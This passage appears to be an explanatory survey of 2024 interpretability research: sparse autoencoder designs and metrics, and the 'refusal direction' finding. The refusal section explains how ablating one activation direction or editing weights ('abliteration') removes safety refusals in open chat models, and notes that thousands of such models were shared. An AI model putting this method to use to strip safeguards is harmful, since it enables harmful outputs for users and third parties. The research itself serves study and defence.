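# Interpretability on the Alignment Forum, January to June 2024: Refusal Directions and Sparse Autoencoder Variants

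## Directions, features and sparse autoencoders: the background

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A language model learns its rules through training, which adjusts billions of unlabeled numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In the first half of 2024, a good deal of this research appeared on the AI Alignment Forum. One group found a single direction inside chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Others built and debated sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal state into parts that a person may be able to name.

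The AI Alignment Forum is a website for research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human values. It opened on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum, and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum. The team that runs LessWrong, a larger discussion site, also runs the Forum, and the two sites share a database. In 2021 the Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* put the number of people who could post without review at 50 to 100. Everyone else submits work for approval or posts it on LessWrong, where a Forum member may promote it.

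Many of the authors were scholars of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that there were 63 scholars that winter and that 52% of their presentations featured interpretability, a share the organisers planned to reduce. The mentors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the Forum's first report on SAEs.

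### Inside a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The length of this list is fixed within each model and ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into a probability for every possible next token.

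An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the input.

Layers in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. After layer *n* the vector for a token is

x = (the token's initial vector) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer *n*)

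and this running total is the residual stream. What layer 3 adds stays available to layer 20 unless some layer in between cancels it. Because every layer reads the stream through a matrix of weights and writes to it through another, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. The 500th number in the vector therefore has no better claim to a meaning of its own than any mixture of the 500th and the 501st. Anyone looking for meaning in the residual stream has to look for directions.

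### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction, given by a unit vector *d* in the space of activations. The dot product x · d then measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation x, and adding a positive multiple of *d* to x strengthens it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) drew much of their support for this idea from earlier work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also argued that a neuron can pick out a concept stored as a direction in a single step, because it starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, whereas other ways of storing the concept would take several layers to read.

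The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings that some interpretable concepts have a more complicated geometry than a single line. For instance, the days of the week can lie around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

A second hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. This would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A model could store concepts along these directions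 instead, with some interference, since a concept that is present would also register faintly along the directions of absent ones.

Storing more concepts than there are dimensions causes little interference if each concept is rare. Two concepts that each occur on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, coincide on only one token in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of rarity in a toy network that had to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 registers at about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction, and the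 network needs a nonlinear step to filter out these false readings.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a still simpler case, in which two rare concepts share one dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each concept unexplained, but a readout that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly, because one concept can use positive values and the other negative values.

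It is harder to establish whether large language models do the same, mainly because nobody has a list of the concepts a trained model uses. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what their toy results implied for real networks. Mixed neurons are weak evidence because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a model that stored its concepts at right angles would also have mixed neurons if those directions did not line up with the neurons.

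### The standard sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, each activation is a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set. An SAE attempts this without a starting list of concepts. Researchers collect many activations from a trained model and, without changing the model, train the SAE to decompose and reconstruct each one. The SAE has more units than the activation has dimensions, often many times more. Much of the literature uses "feature" both for these units and for the concepts they may represent. From here on, "feature" means only an SAE unit together with the direction it writes. This definition leaves open whether the model itself uses any such concept.

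Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used what was by then the standard design:

1. The encoder computes a number for each feature *i*. It takes the dot product of the activation x with a learned set of weights wᵢ and adds a learned constant bᵢ.
2. A function called ReLU turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the feature's activation, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).
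3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by fᵢ, sums the results and adds a constant vector b. This gives the reconstruction, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total amount of feature activation at a rate λ that the researcher chooses. The penalty multiplies each fᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing its output by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate. When all the directions have length 1, the penalty is just λ times the sum of the fᵢ. Without a penalty the problem has no unique answer, because with more directions than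 dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum.

A toy case with two dimensions and three features shows the parts at work. Suppose feature 1 is active on French text and has direction (1, 0), feature 2 is active on legal text with direction (0.6, 0.8), and feature 3 is active on computer code with direction (−0.8, 0.6). All the constants are zero. A token from a French contract produces the activation x = (4.2, 1.6). The encoder weights for the French feature are (1, −0.75), which gives 4.2 − 1.2 = 3. Those for the legal feature are (0, 1.25), which gives 2. The code feature's weights equal its direction and give −2.4, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder then computes

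3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6)

and the reconstruction is exact. The encoder weights for the French feature differ from its direction for a reason. A plain dot product of x with (1, 0) comes to 4.2, too high by 1.2, because the legal direction partly overlaps the French one. The encoder has to learn to subtract that interference.

The penalty in this example is 5λ. The SAE could also use the French feature alone, at 4.2, and reconstruct x as (4.2, 0). The squared error would then be 1.6² = 2.56 and the penalty 4.2λ. With λ at 0.1, the two-feature answer has a much lower total loss, 0.5 against 2.98. Once λ rises above 3.2, the one-feature answer has the lower loss, and the legal content disappears from the description. Every SAE of this kind has to trade accuracy against sparsity.

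The approach reached the Forum on 13 December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture, an AI safety company, generated artificial activations from a known set of directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained SAEs on them. The decoder came to match the true directions across an almost tenfold range of λ, which mildly surprised the researchers. Results from a small language model looked so different that the researchers were unsure what they had found. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported better results with real models.

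Anthropic's first large result followed in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations, and focused on a run with 4,096 features. One of these features was active mainly on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, had a very similar feature. No single neuron was equivalent to the Arabic feature. The team chose this example because it was easy to check, so it proves that such features exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

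### Four measures

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for judging whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. By early 2024, researchers mostly reported some combination of four metrics.

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The French contract token above has two. A low L0 gives short descriptions, which a person may be able to read.

Reconstruction error is the distance between x and x̂, usually squared and averaged over many tokens. It is easy to compute, but a low value does not show that the SAE has found the right features. On Conjecture's artificial data, SAEs with too weak a penalty reconstructed the activations well but missed the true directions. Mistakes of the same size also count equally, whether or not later layers are sensitive to them.

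KL divergence deals with that last problem by looking at the model's output. The researcher runs the model once as normal and once with x̂ in place of x, and compares the two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q:

KL = Σ P(token) × ln[P(token) / Q(token)]

The KL divergence is zero when the model's token probabilities are the same with and without the SAE. If the model originally gives two tokens 50% probability each, and the SAE changes this to 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51.

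Loss recovered also measures the effect on the output, but against the text that actually came next. A language model's own loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. The researcher measures this loss for the original model, for the model with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, and for the model with the activation deleted, usually by setting it to zero. Then

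loss recovered = (loss with deletion − loss with SAE) / (loss with deletion − original loss)

A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that does no better than deletion scores 0%. Suppose the original loss is 2, deletion raises it to 13, and the SAE brings it to 3. The score is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%, but the model has become much worse. The probability it typically gives the correct token has fallen from about 13.5% (a loss of 2) to about 5% (a loss of 3). The score is high because deleting a whole layer's activation raises the loss so much that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. Readers therefore need the losses as well as the percentage to tell how much damage the SAE does.

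### The main posts, March to June 2024

LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* index lists about thirty posts from these four months. The most important are below, along with the refusal post and the paper Anthropic published on its own site.

- 5 March: a report that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT, a model trained on a board game.
- 29 March: *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, by Wes Gurnee.
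- 19 April: the first progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.
- 23 April: Glen Taggart's *ProLU*, which replaces the ReLU step.
- 25 April: Google DeepMind's Gated SAE, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).
- 27 April: *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues, a MATS project.
- 17 May: a post on end-to-end SAEs, which aim to preserve the model's output instead of the activation at one layer.
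- 21 May: *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.
- 2 June: *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, by J Bostock.
- 3 June: *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a user named Robert_AIZI.
- 6 June: OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, posted by Leo Gao.

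## The refusal direction: how it was found and what it shows

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso studied what happens inside a model when it refuses, starting with Llama-2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. They looked for a circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour, and found six attention heads (units within an attention layer) that seemed to matter. Replacing these heads' outputs on a harmless prompt with their outputs on a harmful one was enough to make the model refuse. But Arditi reported in a Forum comment that the model still strongly refused harmful prompts with the heads switched off, so other routes through the network had to lead to refusal too.

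A larger team, which included Wes Gurnee and Neel Nanda, pursued the question in the MATS programme that winter. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe how the standard tools for finding circuits gave them rough outlines but little insight. They turned to directions instead, and hypothesised that many different harmful prompts produce one signal in the residual stream, which triggers refusal. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusal, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests. In June, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported fuller tests of both predictions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

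### Difference in means, removal and addition

To find a candidate direction, the team ran a model on harmful instructions and on harmless ones and recorded the activations at the same layer and token position. If μ is the average activation on the harmful set and ν the average on the harmless set, the difference in means is

r = μ − ν

and dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The team used the tokens that the chat format places after the user's instruction, where the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. Every layer and position gives its own candidate. For the paper, the team picked the one that best stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

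Directional ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along r̂:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Activation addition adds the whole difference vector:

x′ = x + r

The researchers removed the direction at every layer and every token, but added it only at the layer it came from.

A toy model with two-dimensional activations shows both operations. Suppose two harmful prompts give (8, 2) and (6, 0), and two harmless prompts give (3, −2) and (5, −4). The averages are (7, 1) and (4, −3), so r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful prompt gives x = (9, 2). Its dot product with r̂ is 5.4 + 1.6 = 7, and removal produces

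(9, 2) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, −3.6)

which has nothing left along r̂ and lies close to the harmless average. For addition, take the harmless activation (3, −2), whose dot product with r̂ is only 0.2. Adding r gives (6, 2), with a dot product of 5.2. The average harmful prompt has 5.

Subtracting r has a different effect from removal. In the toy model, subtraction turns (9, 2) into (6, −2), which still has a component of 2 along r̂, and moves the harmless (3, −2) to −4.8 along r̂, far outside the normal range. Removal sets every prompt's component along r̂ to zero, which is about where harmless prompts already are. Arditi gave this as one reason why removal worked much better in real models.

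Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal. Adding it on harmless requests tests whether it is sufficient, since those requests give the model no other reason to refuse. The six heads in Llama-2 had proved sufficient but not necessary. Removing a direction can stop refusal where removing a set of heads does not, because several components may write the same signal into the residual stream, and erasing the signal there removes it from all of them at once. Other directions may also pass both tests.

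### Results in thirteen models

The paper covers 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the team computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used another 32 of each to choose one. They tested removing the direction on 100 new harmful instructions and adding it on 100 harmless ones.

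The researchers scored the responses in two ways. The refusal score is the share of responses that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It ignores the rest of the response, so a response that apologises and then complies counts as a refusal, and nonsense counts as compliance. The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classifies as safe, and nonsense counts as safe. Arditi gave the example of a broken model that only repeats the word "turtle", which would score 0 for refusal and 1 for safety. A fall in both scores is therefore much better evidence than a fall in only one.

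Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Removing the direction lowered both scores, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The addition test relied on the refusal score alone, so it is weaker evidence of complete refusals.

The team also used the finding to make a lasting edit to the models' weights that disables refusal. To see what else this changed, they ran the edited models on four standard tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by the following number of percentage points.

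| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores in the first three columns rise about as often as they fall, but the TruthfulQA score falls every time. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

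The researchers said they did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. They also said the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They considered all their measures of coherence flawed, and described the paper as more of an existence proof than a study of how best to extract the direction.

They also made no claim about what the direction represents. They called it the "refusal direction" for convenience, but it might represent harm, danger or no concept that a person could name. The design leaves this open because the models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones, so the average difference between the two sets cannot separate "this request is harmful" from "I should refuse".

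### What was new, and whether to publish it

The post gained a section on related work the day after it appeared, following an argument in the comments. Andy Zou, lead author of the 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*, had written that section 6.2 of his paper showed exactly the same thing. Zou also pointed to an online demonstration in which adding a "harmlessness" direction stopped a model from refusing.

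Arditi replied that section 6.2 was about harmfulness, not refusal. Zou and colleagues had found directions in one model, Vicuna 13B, that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with about 90% accuracy. The accuracy held up when they added jailbreaks, pieces of text that get a model to comply, so the directions were not tracking refusal. The paper also described a way to make the model refuse more, but none to make it refuse less. The demonstration covered one prompt on one model, and Arditi's team had not known about it. Zou answered that stopping refusal was just the same operation with a minus sign. Arditi's team had tried subtraction, but could not consistently stop refusal that way while keeping the model coherent.

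In the new section, the authors acknowledged that Zou and colleagues had already added a direction to cause refusal, raising refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. They also credited Nina Rimsky and colleagues, who in 2023 had extracted a refusal direction from pairs of multiple-choice answers. Steering with that direction changed the model's multiple-choice answers but did not stop it from refusing in open-ended conversation. Rimsky had supervised Arditi and Obeso's first project and became a co-author of the June paper. The authors apologised for the omission but still disputed that the work was a duplicate. Their advance, which was narrower than the title suggests, was to show that removing one direction reliably stops refusal in many models with little other damage.

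Commenters also disagreed about how strongly this result supported interpretability research. One argued that it gave no new reason to trust the field's methods, because developers could already remove refusal by further training. Another replied that the team had chosen a practically important behaviour in advance, and that this is harder than searching a model for anything interpretable and finding, for example, a feature for Arabic.

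The researchers did not think publishing introduced a new risk, because anyone could already undo a model's safety training cheaply by training it further, and the developers had released versions of these models without safety training. They hoped that evidence of how fragile the safeguards were would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models openly and encourage better safety training.

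In a later review of the post, written once the paper had more than 400 citations, Nanda agreed with most of this, except for the assumption that anyone who wanted a model without refusals would simply retrain one. "I was wrong on that one—there was real demand!" Nanda wrote. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had "abliterated" in their names, after an adaptation of the technique, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. Nanda guessed that the method spread because it was easier and cheaper than retraining and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. Nanda still believed that such models would have been available anyway, and did not know whether the hoped-for awareness of weak safeguards had changed anything.

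### One direction or many?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a refusal direction by training a vector rather than averaging activations. They trained it so that adding it caused refusal, removing it stopped refusal, and removing it left the answers to harmless requests unchanged. In seven models, most of them newer than those in the 2024 paper, removing the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 8.3 points, while removing the trained vector lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4. The difference in means evidently contained something besides refusal.

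They then looked for whole regions of directions that have these effects. Such a region is a cone, made up of every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to one another and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. With two b's, the cone is a 90-degree wedge. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with several dimensions in which all the directions control refusal. Right angles alone do not make two directions independent, because later layers can mix them, so that removing one changes how strongly the other appears. The researchers therefore applied a stricter test, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected, and still found several. This contradicts the 2024 claim that refusal depends on a one-dimensional subspace. The earlier experiments had shown that one direction is enough to control refusal,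 and that result stands.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern in refusals of questions that a model cannot answer correctly. In Qwen3-1.7B, three methods produced directions that were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along any of them turned most wrong answers into openings typical of a refusal, but only about a third of those openings led to actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, gave the same rate. The directions in this small model therefore control little more than how the answer begins, which is a reason for caution about any refusal score that counts stock phrases.

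Other researchers have separated harmfulness from refusal, which the 2024 method could not do. According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Jailbreaks can affect one without the other. The 2024 team had seen a hint of this in one model, Qwen 1.8B, with one jailbreak. When they added the jailbreak after a harmful instruction, their direction remained strong within the instruction but became much weaker at the tokens that follow it, where the answer begins. Ifebi and colleagues found a comparable gap across languages. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the activations, even where the model often complied.

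All of these studies except Kazei's concern harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others covered requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. The similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes, but only 0.13 (about 83 degrees apart) between a general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests.

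Yet steering along these directions had nearly the same effect. The test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the unsteered models refused half of each. With strong steering, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of both, whichever direction the researchers used. The refusals differed mainly in style, with one direction producing moral objections, another reminders that the model is not human, and another short expressions of confusion. One exception was Qwen 7B, where the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rates. Even quite different directions will look alike when a model refuses nearly everything, so the better evidence for a shared effect is that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as the steering became stronger.

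Joad and colleagues used SAEs to explain how such different directions could have such similar effects. They looked for features that were active more often on prompts the model should refuse. A small core of these features recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few and matched a particular style or subject. Steering with a handful of the refusal features reproduced the effect, while steering with random features had much less effect.

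A simple calculation shows how a shared core reconciles the two findings. Let c be the core direction, and let s₁ and s₂ be two styles, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Two refusal directions might then be

d₁ = 0.71c + 0.71s₁ and d₂ = 0.71c + 0.71s₂

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart. Adding either one still strengthens the core they share by the same amount, and whether the model refuses depends on that core. The angle between the directions reflects their different styles.

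An experimenter can strengthen the effect of adding a vector by adding more of it, but removing a direction a second time has no further effect. Removing d₁ from an activation consisting only of c leaves 0.5c − 0.5s₁, so half of the core signal remains. This may help explain why, in a mixed pool of harmful prompts, removing the direction for a single category usually left most refusals in place, whereas removing a direction derived from all 11 categories stopped most of them.

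The effect of removing a safety direction also depends on the type of refusal. Removal largely stopped safety refusals, but Gemma still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. For questions that treat the model as a person, Gemma still refused 45% and Llama 64%. A model without its safety direction can still decline because a request is incomplete, unanswerable, or beyond the model's abilities.

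## New kinds of sparse autoencoder and the faults they address

Researchers found the refusal direction because they knew what to look for. SAEs can find directions without that knowledge, but they help only if training leads them to the right ones. By early 2024 the standard design had two known faults. Its L1 penalty makes feature activations too small, and an SAE can reconstruct activations well while losing information that the model uses. Most of the new designs from that spring address one of these faults.

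### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty keeps most features inactive, but it also lowers the activation of every feature that remains active. The simplest case has one dimension and one feature, with a direction of length 1. If the true activation is x and the SAE assigns the feature the value f, the loss is

(x − f)² + λf

Its slope with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = x − λ/2

With λ = 0.5, an activation of 2 becomes 1.75 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.05. Both fall by 0.25, so the strong feature loses an eighth of its activation and the weak one loses most of it. Anything below 0.25 becomes 0.

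Wright and Sharkey (2024) measured this effect, called shrinkage, in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a MATS project posted in February. They trained SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open model. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations. In the one-feature case, how often a feature is active should not affect shrinkage, because its frequency multiplies the whole loss and does not change where the loss is lowest. In practice, more frequent features needed more correction, which the one-feature derivation cannot explain.

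To fix this, Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE as usual, gave each feature a scaling factor, and then trained those factors without the penalty. This cut the squared error by 6% and undid 16% of the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the model's loss) that the SAE caused. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. They kept the encoder frozen because training it without the penalty made far more features active.

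Anthropic had tried to change the penalty itself, using the tanh function, which levels off and so penalizes strong activations little more than moderate ones. Its researchers wrote on their Transformer Circuits Thread that the approach no longer seemed promising, and welcomed Wright and Sharkey's result.

### Separating detection from measurement

A standard encoder determines both which features are active and how strongly. Only the choice of features needs a penalty. In April, Google DeepMind's interpretability team introduced the Gated SAE in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which computes two numbers for each feature:

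gate: πᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

magnitude: mᵢ = exp(rᵢ) × (wᵢ · x) + cᵢ

The feature's activation is ReLU(mᵢ) if πᵢ is positive, and 0 otherwise. Because mᵢ and πᵢ use the same weights wᵢ, the design adds only two learned numbers per feature. In the one-feature case, a gate with b = −0.25 and a magnitude with r = c = 0 remove weak noise without shrinking larger values, so 0.2 becomes 0 while 0.3 and 2 stay the same.

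The gate is hard to train because it is either open or closed. A tiny change in its weights usually changes nothing, which gives gradient descent, the standard training method, no signal to follow. The team therefore used a loss with three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is the reconstruction computed with ReLU(πᵢ) as the feature activations. Without this third term, only the penalty would train the gates, and it would close them all. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the penalised values do not influence the feature directions.

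The team tested the design on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma 7B and a one-layer model. Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active features as standard ones for similar reconstruction, even though the standard SAEs had 50% more features to make up for needing less compute to train. Human raters judged 342 features without knowing which kind of SAE they came from. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded only that Gated features were about as interpretable as standard ones.

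Fixing shrinkage explains only a small part of this improvement. The researchers froze the directions of trained standard SAEs and learned a new scale and shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to Gated SAEs. The L1 penalty evidently leads to worse directions as well as smaller activations, and rescaling can't fix the directions.

Commenters discussed how to measure shrinkage at length. Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to trace circuits in language models, pointed out that if two vectors of equal length point in different directions, shortening one brings it closer to the other. For example, if the original activation is (5, 0) but the SAE can only produce multiples of (0.8, 0.6), the closest it can get is (3.2, 2.4), which has length 4. The reconstruction is 20% too short even without a penalty. Comparisons of length like Wright and Sharkey's therefore mix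 the effect of the penalty with the effect of imperfect directions.

The DeepMind team replied that it had designed its measure, γ, to avoid this. Dividing the reconstructions by γ brings them as close as possible to the originals. In the example γ is 1, because (3.2, 2.4) already has the best length. If a penalty reduced that length to 3, γ would be 0.75. But Marks had also found an error in the paper, which defined γ as the best factor for scaling the *original* to match the reconstruction. That definition gives 0.64 in the example, which wrongly indicates shrinkage. The team thanked Marks, corrected two equations and redrew its graph. The Gated SAE post's main claim still held, since the error is very small when γ is close to 1.

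Glen Taggart's ProLU, posted two days before the Gated SAE, reaches nearly the same function by a shorter route. Let m be the dot product of the activation with the feature's encoder weights, and b the feature's constant, or bias. Then

ProLU(m, b) = m if m > 0 and m + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

The standard encoder computes ReLU(m + b), so a negative b that screens out noise also lowers every activation that passes. ProLU instead multiplies ReLU(m) by a step function that equals 1 when m + b is positive and 0 otherwise, so b only sets the threshold. As with the gate, training is difficult because the true gradient for b is zero almost everywhere, so Taggart substituted an invented one. If the step is assumed to have a slope of 1 wherever it equals 1, the product rule gives an active feature a gradient of m for b and 1 + m for m, instead of the true 0 and 1. Taggart found these gradients by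 experiment and only later derived them this way. Taggart suggested that the gains might come less from preserving the size of activations than from gradients that happen to favour having few active features.

### TopK, and how the designs compare

OpenAI removed the sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error alone. The researcher chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

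*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI first released in June 2024, compared the four designs. For a given L0, TopK and Gated SAEs had about the same reconstruction error, ProLU had more, and the standard ReLU design had the most. TopK reconstructions also did the least damage to GPT-2 small's predictions when inserted into the model. This ranking comes from the team that was proposing TopK, but its results for Gated SAEs agree with DeepMind's.

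Gao and colleagues also tested for shrinkage by fixing which features were active and searching for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the encoder's activations in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. As in DeepMind's experiment, correcting the activations closed only part of the gap between the designs.

A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token exactly *k* features, however simple or complicated the text. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, 2024) relaxed this by applying the limit across a whole batch of tokens, which improved reconstruction further.

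Removing the L1 penalty may not remove every cause of shrinkage. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues analysed mathematically when an SAE can recover the concepts behind superposed activations. They found that it generally fails unless the concepts are extremely rare, with some concepts coming out too weak and others vanishing. Interference between concepts can cause both faults on its own. Suppose concept A has direction (1, 0), concept B has direction (−0.6, 0.8), and the encoder measures each with a plain dot product. If both are present at strength 1, A registers at 0.4. If B has strength 2 instead, A registers at −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. Rare concepts are less affected because they seldom occur together. As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in training to the dimensions that mix several concepts.

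### Preserving what the model uses

Wes Gurnee's March post on reconstruction errors raised doubts about how well squared error reflects damage to the model. On 17 May Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, posted an alternative it had developed with Jordan Taylor, a MATS scholar.

The accompanying paper by Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, gives an example of a standard SAE representing information that has little effect on the model's output. Just before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, activations vary most along one direction, mainly because the first token of each text has an extreme value there. At all other positions, the exact value hardly matters. Replacing it with the value from another text changed the model's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the 29 next most variable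 directions. The standard SAE still reproduced the value accurately, and had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from that direction. One of the new SAEs had two features in the same cluster.

An end-to-end SAE does not try to reconstruct the activation at its own layer. During training, the researchers insert its output x̂ into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones:

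loss = KL divergence + λ Σ fᵢ

The model's weights stay fixed, so only the SAE changes. The danger is that x̂ could produce the right predictions by a different route through the later layers, for instance by exploiting a transformation that the model normally uses for something else. The SAE's features would then describe a computation that the original model does not perform. The researchers therefore trained a second version with an extra term:

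β × (average over later layers *k* of ‖x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾‖²)

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation at layer *k*, and x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation at that layer with the SAE inserted. The average leaves out the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can discard information that no later layer uses.

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts. The last column gives the increase in the model's loss from 3.139, its value without an SAE.
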